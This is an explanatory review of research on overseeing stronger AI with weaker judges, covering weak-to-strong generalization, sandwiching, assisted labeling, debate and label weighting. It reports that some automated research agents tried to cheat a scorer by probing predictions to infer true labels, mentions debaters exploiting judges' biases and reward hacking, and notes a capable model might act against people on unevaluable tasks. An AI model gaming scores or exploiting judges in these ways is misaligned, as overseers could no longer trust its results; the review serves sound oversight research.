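Intermediate models added only 1 point for the largest student when the labels were unfiltered, but 4.1 points when a trust function selected the labels. So bootstrapping may depend on removing errors before the next model learns from them. Trust functions must be trained on known answers, so this method cannot yet bootstrap from human judgment to tasks that nobody can check.

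### What pretraining has to supply

If weak labels work by eliciting what a student already knows, they should fail on a student that has learned little. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. They trained each copy on labels from a smaller judge, such as Pythia-1B or OLMo-1B, using preference datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness.

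The earliest copies, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat their judge. Later copies beat it, and their scores rose with further pretraining before leveling off and fluctuating. This is good evidence that beating the judge depends on what a network learns in pretraining, not only on its size.

Yao and colleagues also found that students did better when a linear probe could predict the right preference from the pretrained model's representations. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' scores. Some of that relationship comes from the design, because the students were also linear classifiers attached to a frozen model, and both measurements depend on what a linear classifier can extract. The relationship might be weaker for students whose whole network is trained.

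Their mathematical model explains how a student can learn something better than its labels. It treats the correct rule as a direction in a space with many dimensions and the student's rule as another direction. Let D be the distance between them, μ the strength with which true labels would pull the student toward the correct rule, and φ the largest bias that the judge's labels can add. The pull toward the correct rule is then at least

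μD² − φD = D(μD − φ)

This is positive whenever D is larger than φ/μ. If μ is 1 and φ is 0.2, training pulls the student toward the correct rule as long as the student is more than 0.2 away from it. When the student is closer than that, the judge's bias may be stronger than the pull. More labels with the same bias would not remove this limit.

The formula applies only if the student starts close enough to the correct rule, and in the theory, pretraining provides that starting point. A student that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing, even from true labels. Yao and colleagues can guarantee progress only if the student starts within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the type of network, but in simulations this range extended to about 50 degrees. They represent pretraining by a much simpler procedure that finds the main direction of variation in the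 data, so we can't infer from these angles how much knowledge a real language model needs.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies a two-layer reward model in which each task depends on one feature, again a direction in a large space. Pretraining has already narrowed the student's search to a smaller subspace that contains the right direction, and the student finds that direction by training on the judge's labels.

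The number of training examples needed grows as s^(3/2), where s is the number of dimensions in the smaller subspace. The formula does not include the original number of dimensions. If pretraining narrows 10,000 dimensions to 100, the student needs about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This makes precise the claim that a pretrained student needs few labels, though it still has something to learn from them.

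Awano and Suzuki also prove that this training can preserve the student's other features, while standard fine-tuning on the true task reward can damage related ones. But their weak-to-strong student trains on inputs concentrated in the relevant subspace, and the standard student trains on inputs from the whole space. The advantage may come more from the choice of inputs than from the weakness of the judge.

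Both theories assume a fairly good judge. Yao and colleagues assume the judge's bias is limited, and Awano and Suzuki require the judge to be already nearly aligned with the correct feature. Neither result covers a judge who is close to guessing on the hard cases, even if the student knows a lot.

### Preference labels in 2026

Results on reward modeling have improved since 2023, but they vary widely. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from judges with 1 to 1.7 billion. Across six preference datasets and two model families, ordinary training on the weak labels produced a larger model that beat its judge on the same dataset in nine of 12 combinations. Adding the confidence loss improved the result in six combinations and worsened it in the other six.

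The PGRs for ordinary training ran from −89% to about 1,000%, but the highest figure represents an accuracy gain of only 0.82 percentage points, in a case where training on true labels would have beaten the judge by less than 0.1 points. The gap between judge and ceiling never exceeded about 5.3 points, so these experiments cannot show what happens when a student could far surpass its judge.

Students trained on weak labels averaged about 1 point below the ceiling on the dataset they had trained on, and 6.4 points below it on other datasets. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those 6.4 points to the weak judge, since the rest would have remained with true labels. They reduced the 1.15 points to 0.23 by penalizing changes to the student's internal representations during training. The improvement fits the elicitation argument, since the penalty protects what the student learned before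 it saw the judge's labels. Even with the penalty, one Qwen student did worse than its judge when tested on a different helpfulness dataset.

Some newer methods no longer train the student to copy the weaker model's answers. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) scales the updates to the student's own behavior according to how a weak model changes as it improves. The student learns a direction of improvement from the weak model without having to reach the same answers.

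*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) transfers reasoning skill from a small math expert to a larger student. The student trained only on math, but its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 38.9% to 56.5%. The small expert scored 51.8%, and a student trained by ordinary distillation scored 54.4%. On a test of following instructions, the new method raised the student's score slightly, while ordinary distillation lowered it slightly. Skill learned from a weaker model can therefore carry over to another subject, but the expert's skill was in math, where answers are easy to check.

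The largest recent gains on preference labels came from AI agents searching for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a judge with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including training on all the weak labels and training only on the confident ones, and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

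The agents' methods differ in what they do with uncertain labels:

- One reached a PGR of 0.68 by training first on the half of the labels the judge was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate.
- Another reached 0.62 by keeping every case but moving labels toward 50% when the student seemed to learn little from them.
- A third reached 0.75 by discarding half the labels. It kept those that best fitted the student's internal representations, and it preferred moderate uncertainty in the judge to extreme confidence.
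- A fourth reached 0.93. It gave more weight to cases where the judge agreed with a pattern in the student's internal activity, then adjusted the student, without using labels, to give confident answers that stayed the same when the two options changed places.

All four beat the best hand-tuned method by a wide margin, and only one of them permanently discards a fixed share of the labels. This gives some support to keeping uncertain cases, although the methods also differ in many other ways. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning on the test data. Some also looked for ways to cheat, such as changing one prediction at a time and using the score to infer the true label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

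On new datasets, which provide a fairer test, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was about twice the best hand-tuned result. The second method reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training, which were much less accurate on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using helpfulness preference data and Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's immediate preferences between pairs of answers were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they had it choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first.

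## The case for helping the judge before training: sandwiching experiments

Developers who filter out uncertain labels and developers who train on the judge's best guesses both treat the judge's ability as fixed. But a reviewer who is unsure about a proof may become sure after reading it for an hour, or after a model points to the one step that needs checking. The argument for assistance is that developers should first help the judge label more cases well, then decide what to do with the labels that are still uncertain.

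Assistance can change the judge's accuracy, confidence or both. The invented judge was sure of 700 labels, 590 of them right, and unsure of another 300. Suppose an AI assistant makes the judge sure of 200 of those 300. If 180 of the 200 are now right, a confidence filter keeps 900 labels, accuracy rises from 84% to 86%, and the student gets far more supervision on hard work. But if the judge is still right on only 60% of the 200, the filter adds 120 right labels and 80 wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 79%, even though the judge is just as confident as in the first case.

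So assistance improves filtering only if it makes the judge more accurate as well as more confident. To check this, researchers need tasks that are too hard for the judge but have answers that someone else can verify.

### How sandwiching works

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a design for such experiments in 2021 and called it sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people, the non-experts, and less capable than another, the experts. The non-experts must get good work out of the model, and the experts can tell whether they succeeded.

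One of Cotra's examples is a model that writes short computer programs. Software engineers first train it with demonstrations and feedback, which sets a standard. People who can't code then try to reach that standard without the engineers. They might have other models explain technical terms, divide the problem among many people, or get the model to justify its work in simpler language.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the process as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep working until they are convinced the model performs well. The experts then check the result. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and start again. The goal is a method reliable enough for non-experts to use correctly on the first attempt, with no experts to check them.

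The experts' answers must stay hidden until the end because a developer supervising work that no human can judge would have no such answers. Non-experts who saw them earlier might succeed by copying the experts, and their method would be useless where there are no experts to copy.

### The worry about work that only looks good

In the online discussion of Cotra's proposal, one commenter argued that training on human feedback selects for work that looks good to the people judging it, whether or not it is good. The commenter expected projects that measured their success entirely by human feedback to fail, but also to produce the most impressive demonstrations, because the training rewards looking impressive. The commenter liked sandwiching more than any other part of the proposal because it addresses this failure directly, but gave an 80% probability that solving the sandwiching problem in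 a way that works across domains would require major conceptual progress.

Cotra agreed that experts must be absent from the training process and regretted not stressing this more. Cotra also accepted that the problem might need conceptual progress, but thought that trying to solve it could produce that progress. According to another reply, few people had tried yet, so nobody knew whether the problem was fairly easy or very hard.

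The commenter answered that people have faced similar problems for centuries. A business owner who knows little law hires a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. They usually write a worse contract than an owner with legal training would. Someone else suggested that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well. A year of study is too expensive in business, but AI assistance might one day provide the same benefit more cheaply.

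A second critic questioned whether sandwiching works for moral questions. If non-experts and experts disagree about abortion, neither group is necessarily mistaken, so it isn't clear that matching the experts would count as success. Sandwiching makes most sense for questions that have a right answer.

### The first demonstration

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran the first experiment of this kind using two multiple-choice tests, MMLU for general knowledge and QuALITY for reading. QuALITY's questions are about short stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they couldn't read the whole story.

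Ten people took part, five on MMLU and five on QuALITY. They answered 100 questions with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong, then a different 100 without it. The researchers dropped the best performer from each group, leaving four people per test. The two who were dropped had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without the chatbot, so they already had the skills it was supposed to supply.

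| Who answered | MMLU accuracy | QuALITY accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model's best result and 18 to 28 points higher than people working alone. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On MMLU, some asked about each answer choice separately, resetting the conversation in between, to check whether its answers contradicted each other.

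Confidence rose on both tests, but it moved closer to accuracy only on QuALITY. Average confidence there went from 38% to 75%, close to the assisted accuracy of 77%, and the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 17 points to 7. On MMLU, average confidence went from 54% to 80% while accuracy reached only 75%, and that gap doubled from 6 points to 12.

A confidence filter would have removed few of the remaining errors. The combined vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, and 81% of those answers were right. A developer who kept only these answers would still have had about 16 of the 22 errors. On QuALITY, the vote reached maximum confidence on 89 questions and was right on 88% of them, so about 11 of 14 errors would have remained. The method of combining votes probably made this worse, because it multiplied the participants' probabilities as if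 their judgments were independent, although all four had consulted the same chatbot.

The experiment was also easier than real oversight in one respect, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues tested only assisted answering and did not train a model on the answers, so they did not show that assisted labels produce a better student. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies assistance as a source of training rewards, but with models as judges instead of people.

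### When people simply defer to the model

Better answers do not necessarily mean people have become better at evaluating a model. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' experiment. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern, but QuALITY did not.

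Recchia and colleagues suggest that some participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. The message counts are only weak evidence for this, since harder questions probably lead to longer conversations. But if the explanation is right, part of the MMLU gain came from combining the person's knowledge with the model's answers. That part would shrink as models became able to answer everything the person could.

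Recchia and colleagues then tested assistance on questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer version of the paper by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, describes a preliminary experiment in which 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which had given the right answer to three of the four when asked directly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's first answer every time.

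Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for each of the two answers. They scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. But they did better on the questions the model had got wrong, and they moved less toward its answer overall. Reading both arguments seems to have made people less deferential to the model, but not more accurate overall.

In the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They recruited 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

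The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them scored 73%, compared with 74% for those who did not. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so about 16 hours of research per person produced no improvement over accepting every answer.

Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. This is weak evidence, because a person with no training in surgery or law may miss a mistake.

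The research was of some use, because confidence in GPT-4's answers rose more when they were right than when they were wrong. But a filter with a fixed confidence threshold would probably have let through more of GPT-4's errors after the research than before it.

These results apply to fairly weak assistance. When specialists reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, they judged only 39% likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Better suggestions might have worked, and Recchia and colleagues say that their null results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. But the results do show that beating unassisted people is too easy a test, because if assisted judges cannot beat the model's own answers, a developer could get equally good labels from the model alone.

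### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

If knowing the model's answer biases people, one remedy is to hide the answer and show only the evidence behind it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Participants checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. A separate AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers showed different parts of this output to nine groups of about 70 people each and gave a tenth group no help.

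They analyzed the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. These resemble the cases a confidence filter would discard, although here the uncertainty was the AI's, not the person's. People without help were right 69.3% of the time. Showing people the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that raised accuracy significantly, to 73.3%.

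Showing people the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the fact-checker's verdict was right, and did no measurable harm where the verdict was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the verdict was right, but where it was wrong, people did significantly worse than they did without help. These two effects roughly canceled out. Showing two opposing cases, as in a one-round debate, neither helped nor harmed accuracy, perhaps because people ignored them.

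When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with raters who had become better at the task, the evidence no longer helped, and the full display with verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer who relied on assisted labels would have to keep testing whether the assistance still worked.

The largest recent experiment suggests that average accuracy can hide a serious loss. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people. The tasks included spotting deceptive behavior by AI models, unsafe plans by AI agents and factual errors. In one form of assistance, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet proposed up to three answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini broke the task into smaller questions and answered those it was confident about, and people could edit its answers.

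The researchers took the majority answer of three people on each item and compared accuracy on items that the model, working alone, got right or wrong:

| Assistance | Accuracy overall | Where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) | – |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

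Overall accuracy barely changed, but people became much worse at catching the model's mistakes. Without help, they were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, and with Sonnet's suggestions that share fell to about 7%. The drop is especially bad for training if the student resembles the assistant, because the lost labels are then the ones that would have corrected the student.

People who worked with Gemini's smaller questions also reported higher confidence. When Shi and colleagues used confidence to choose between a person's answer and the model's, they chose these people's answers more often. The combined answers were 0.5 points less accurate than with unassisted people, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

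The effect of assistance varied widely between tasks. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, while Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions. That drop may be partly because the assistants could not search the web. The comparison between conditions was also observational, so other differences may have contributed.

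Breaking a task into smaller questions may work better when people have to answer them without help. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions on a test of cultural knowledge, so people mostly reviewed its answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a version in which people answered the smaller questions without seeing the model's answers, and these people did not show the same pattern of overreliance. On the same 122 items, all of which the model was unsure about, showing people its top two answers helped only when the model was right.

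Direct advice can still be worthwhile when the model is much better than the person and its mistakes are easy to notice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking whether requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against a party that has not responded, met a list of requirements. The AI outperformed unassisted people on every requirement. People with its help caught most of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more from its right advice than they lost from its wrong advice. Checking a request against a list of requirements is probably much easier than judging a research proposal or a long proof.

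### Debate with human judges

Debate is meant to keep the judge from deferring to an adviser by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers. The judge then decides which is right. The method depends on false claims being harder to defend than true ones when an opponent can point out their flaws.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent test with people, which had 507 participants. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, with one defending a true statement and the other a false one. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, participants could question a single copy of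 the model, which defended the true statement half the time and the false one the other half.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is still not much better than guessing. Accuracy was higher when the researchers combined the individual judgments into simulated group votes, weighted by confidence. It rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

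Carro and colleagues also tried the combination that matters most for filtering, which is to help the judges first and then keep only the judgments they are sure of. They pooled the judgments people made after a debate and kept only those above a given level of confidence, measured from 0 to 100:

| Minimum confidence | Accuracy of the judgments kept |
|---|---|
| None | 61.3% |
| 75 | 74.0% |
| 85 | 75.0% |

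So judgments made with more confidence after a debate were more likely to be right. But the strictest filter kept only 27.6% of the judgments, and a quarter of those were still wrong. To learn how much of this reliability came from the debate, one would also need the accuracy of equally confident judgments made before it. People who began with low confidence seemed to gain about 4 points more from debate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

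The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant. Researchers often use a weaker model to stand in for a person, but these results suggest that this substitution isn't safe when testing debate.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study using COVID-19 claims, also found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Debate also did less to make people confident in their errors. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 9.9% with debate and 20.0% with a single adviser.

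Debaters can also learn to exploit the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical devices such as jargon and extra length shifted people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them, whether or not that side was right. Training a model against human judges could reward it for using these devices, which is the danger the commenter on Cotra's proposal had in mind.

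A judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, notes that most oversight experiments check the judge's verdict, and few check whether the judge found the actual flaw. A reviewer might reject a faulty program because of a harmless line and miss the real bug. The label would be right, and the reviewer might be sure of it, but the same reasoning could lead the reviewer to reject a sound program next time. *FindTheFlaws* provides expert descriptions of the errors in flawed solutions from medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, so that researchers can check the judge's reasons as well as the verdict.

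## The case for weighting or rerouting uncertain labels

Even with good assistance, a judge will stay unsure about some cases. Filtering can only keep or discard the labels for these cases. The argument for weighting and rerouting is that developers can instead record how unsure the judge was, then use that to limit how much a label influences the student's training or to decide who else should handle the case.

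### How a 60% preference enters the loss

A soft label is a probability instead of a definite choice. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes getting one either by pooling the votes of several judges or by asking each judge for a probability. If three of five judges prefer answer A to answer B, the soft label for A is 0.6, whereas a majority vote would give a hard label of 1.

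Let c be the label and p the reward model's current probability that the judge prefers A. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in the confidence loss, with c as the target and p as the prediction. Training pushes the gap between the two scores up or down in proportion to c − p. A hard label of 1 always pushes the gap up. A label of 0.6 pushes it toward about 0.41, where p is also 0.6. Giving a hard label less weight shrinks the push but leaves its direction unchanged:

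| Treatment of the comparison | Push when the gap is 0 | Push when the gap is 1 | Gap where the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label of 1 | +0.50 | +0.27 | None |
| Hard label of 1, weight 0.2 | +0.10 | +0.05 | None |
| Soft label of 0.6 | +0.10 | −0.13 | 0.41 |
| Deleted | 0 | 0 | – |

At a gap of 0, the soft label and the reduced weight have the same effect. At a gap of 1, the reward model favors A more strongly than the judges did, and only the soft label reduces the gap. Training on all five votes separately would have the same effect as the soft label, except that it would count the comparison five times. Both methods keep the information about how the judges split, which a majority vote discards.

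However, a soft label of 0.6 teaches the reward model that the two answers are nearly equal, which is wrong when one answer is much better and the judges can't tell which. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that soft labels produce smaller score gaps than majority votes do.

Fang and colleagues' accuracy results were mixed. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 71.7% after training on soft labels from one dataset and 75.9% after training on majority votes. With another training dataset, soft labels led to the higher score, 79.4% to 77.7%. Soft labels had a clearer advantage when the researchers used the reward models to train a language model. With the majority-vote reward model, the language model's answers soon got worse as it learned to exploit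 the scores. The researchers did not see the same rapid decline with soft labels. They measured answer quality with a stronger reward model, not with people.

Studies of text classification are also inconclusive. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), soft labels raised the share of implicit arguments that a model found from 61% to 71%, and annotators disagreed most on these cases. However, the two models also had different training objectives, so the labels may not explain the whole gain. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found no significant gain on disputed posts in a hate-speech dataset, though soft labels made the model less confident in its mistakes on borderline posts. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, learning from disagreement affected where the model agreed with its annotators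 more than its overall level of agreement with them. Much of the disagreement in these tasks is about interpretation, so the results are only a loose guide to questions where a right answer exists but the judge can't find it.

### Weighting by reliability

A 3–2 vote means more if the three are careful and the two are not. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimated each annotator's reliability from the votes alone. Their main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers by 227 people. The method has four steps:

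1. Estimate the true preference for each comparison from the votes: A, B or a tie.
2. Estimate how often each person's votes match those preferences, and give reliable people more influence. Repeat the first two steps until the estimates settle.
3. Drop the comparisons that come out as ties.
4. Train with DPO on the rest, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable people agree.

The weight starts from s = 1 − H, where H is the entropy of the vote in bits after adjusting for reliability. The final weight, at the default setting, is

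w = ½[tanh(s) + 1]

where tanh is a function that flattens large values. If five equally reliable people split 3–2, s is about 0.03 and w is 0.51. If they all agree, s is 1 and w is 0.88. A contested comparison therefore still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues also tried filtering by confidence. MultiPref's annotators had rated their own confidence, so the researchers removed the 1,712 of 41,844 annotations (about 4%) marked as not confident or a random guess. The table shows win rates against versions of GPT-4 for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The length-controlled column corrects for the advantage of longer answers.

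| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Confidence filter | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weights only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| New preference estimates only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Weights and new estimates | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The full method did best here. It raised 32 of 36 scores across two models, two datasets and three training methods, but fewer than half of those gains were statistically significant.

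These results are weaker evidence for weighting than they appear. The weights didn't help without the new preference estimates, which work partly by discarding data. The estimates classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary vote counting, so the method discarded more than twice as many comparisons as the baseline. The confidence filter also had little to remove, because annotators had called themselves absolutely confident 69% of the time.

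In a further test, the researchers used s itself as the weight. A 3–2 vote then counted for only 3% as much as a unanimous one, and the gain over ordinary DPO disappeared. Nearly deleting the contested cases may have thrown away useful labels. But smaller weights also make every training update smaller, so the model may have learned less.

The method scores people by how well they agree with the estimated answer. If four reviewers miss a subtle bug and the fifth finds it, the fifth loses influence.

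### Having the improved student label the discarded cases

Doubt can also determine who labels a case. After training on the judge's confident labels, the student may be better than the judge at the questions the filter removed. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tested this on grade-school math (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH):

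1. The weak judge answers each question ten times. Its confidence is the share of attempts that gave the most common answer.
2. The student trains on the questions where that confidence is above a threshold.
3. The trained student answers the discarded questions several times, and the researchers keep those it answers consistently.
4. A fresh copy of the student trains on both sets.

The second pass is meant to repair damage that the filter does. As the researchers raised the threshold, the remaining labels became more accurate, but the average difficulty of the questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. The share of counting and probability problems dropped from 10.8% of the data to 4.3%. Beyond a certain threshold, students got worse even though their labels were more accurate.

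The table gives the PGR at each stage:

| Student and test | All the judge's labels | After the first filter | After the second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 7% | 99% | 121% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 36% | 113% | 121% |
| Deepseek 67B, GSM8K | 51% | 83% | 90% |
| Deepseek 67B, MATH | 66% | 120% | 127% |

Figures above 100% mean that the student beat a copy trained on the official solutions, which were probably not the best training text. Most of the improvement came from the first filter. The second pass added only about 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points of accuracy. These results use the best thresholds, which differed between tasks.

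The second pass also depended on filtering. On GSM8K, adding the student's consistent answers raised the Llama student's accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Adding all its answers either didn't help or lowered accuracy by up to 1.2 points. So the method recovers moderately difficult questions but still discards those that neither model answers consistently. As with Guo and Yang's filter, consistent mistakes get through, and here the next student is trained on them.

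The smoothing in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* moves each of the judge's labels toward the labels of similar questions while keeping it close to its original value. This helps if the judge's errors are scattered, but not if the judge gets a whole type of question wrong, because the labels of similar questions will be wrong too.

### Caution when using the reward

A developer can also leave the labels unchanged and account for the uncertainty later, when using the reward model's scores to train another system. If annotators disagreed about a kind of behavior, the developer can lower the reward for that behavior so that training encourages it less.

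Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tested this in simulated robots and in small grid worlds. In the grid worlds, an agent looks for a goal worth 10 points and can collect 4 points from traps that work against the real objective. Three simulated annotators rate the traps. One is accurate, one finds them mildly appealing and one gives erratic scores. The agent ranks its possible actions by

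J = μ / [1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)]

where μ is the estimated value of the action, σₘ is the disagreement among five value estimates, and σₕ is the disagreement among annotators. With the settings used, λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + σₘ + σₕ. An action worth 4 points with σₘ at 1 and σₕ at 2 would score only 1, so the agent would prefer an undisputed action worth 2.

On the largest grid, the discount cut trap visits over the last 100 episodes by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. Most of the protection came from discounting for the agent's own uncertainty rather than for annotator disagreement. On a smaller grid, an ordinary agent made about 16 trap visits per episode. Discounting for annotator disagreement alone reduced that to 9, discounting for the agent's uncertainty alone reduced it to 4, and using both left almost none.

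The drawback was that the agent learned less, holding back from rewards of every kind until about episode 400 of 500. Training also took two to three times as much computation. The agent's average true return at the end was −4.0, much better than the ordinary agent's −19.8. But an agent that wandered for all 40 steps of an episode, losing 0.1 points per step, would also score −4.0 without ever reaching the goal. Singha reports that the agent did learn to reach the goal, which is hard to reconcile with that score. Singha also warns that such discounting may suppress useful exploration in areas like scientific discovery, where almost everything worth trying is uncertain.

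Work on language models offers some support. Fang and colleagues trained reward models to predict both an average score and a spread for each answer. Votes alone cannot determine both, because doubling every score and every spread leaves the predicted votes unchanged, so they added rough quality ratings from other models. They chose among several answers using a cautious score, such as the average minus 1.28 times the spread, which is the cutoff for the bottom tenth of the predicted scores. More cautious scores selected better answers, according to a stronger reward model.

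### Dividing the work between assistance and generalization

Giving the judge help resolves some uncertain cases but not others. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a blog post about the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, Leike proposes using assisted human judgment wherever it works. Developers would rely on the student's generalization where it doesn't, for example where checking an answer is no easier than producing it or where labels are very scarce.

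The two can also work in sequence. People could judge a set of debates between AI systems, and a strong model could then learn from those judgments how to judge new ones.

Leike also proposes using each approach to check the other. A developer could train a model on assisted judgments, then score it with a reward model that generalized from unassisted human labels. Or the developer could train by generalization and have people use the resulting model to help them look for faults in its own behavior.

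These checks matter to Leike because relying on generalization alone requires a "leap of faith" on tasks nobody can evaluate. A model much more capable than people would probably know when they were taking that leap, and that would be a natural time for it to act against them. Leike would also test consistency in other ways, such as by asking the same question in different wordings. A model that passed enough of these tests would either be truthful or lie with extraordinary consistency. The post includes no experiments on these combinations, and Leike notes that nobody on the team had yet studied how well a reward model trained by generalization holds up when another model optimizes against it.

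Dividing the work between people and an AI requires knowing which to trust on each case. Jain and colleagues used a simple rule: accept the AI's rating if its confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise ask people. Shi, Christ and colleagues tested this rule and several others on their oversight tasks. Claude Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items, but choosing the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or unassisted people had one would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and form of assistance, even the rules that did best in hindsight averaged 0.3 points below using only the more accurate source.

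The confidence signals were too weak to separate right answers from wrong ones reliably. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 73% of the time, and agreement among people was higher for the right answer 64% of the time. Rescaling these scores to match actual accuracy did not reliably help, because it left the ranking of the answers mostly unchanged.

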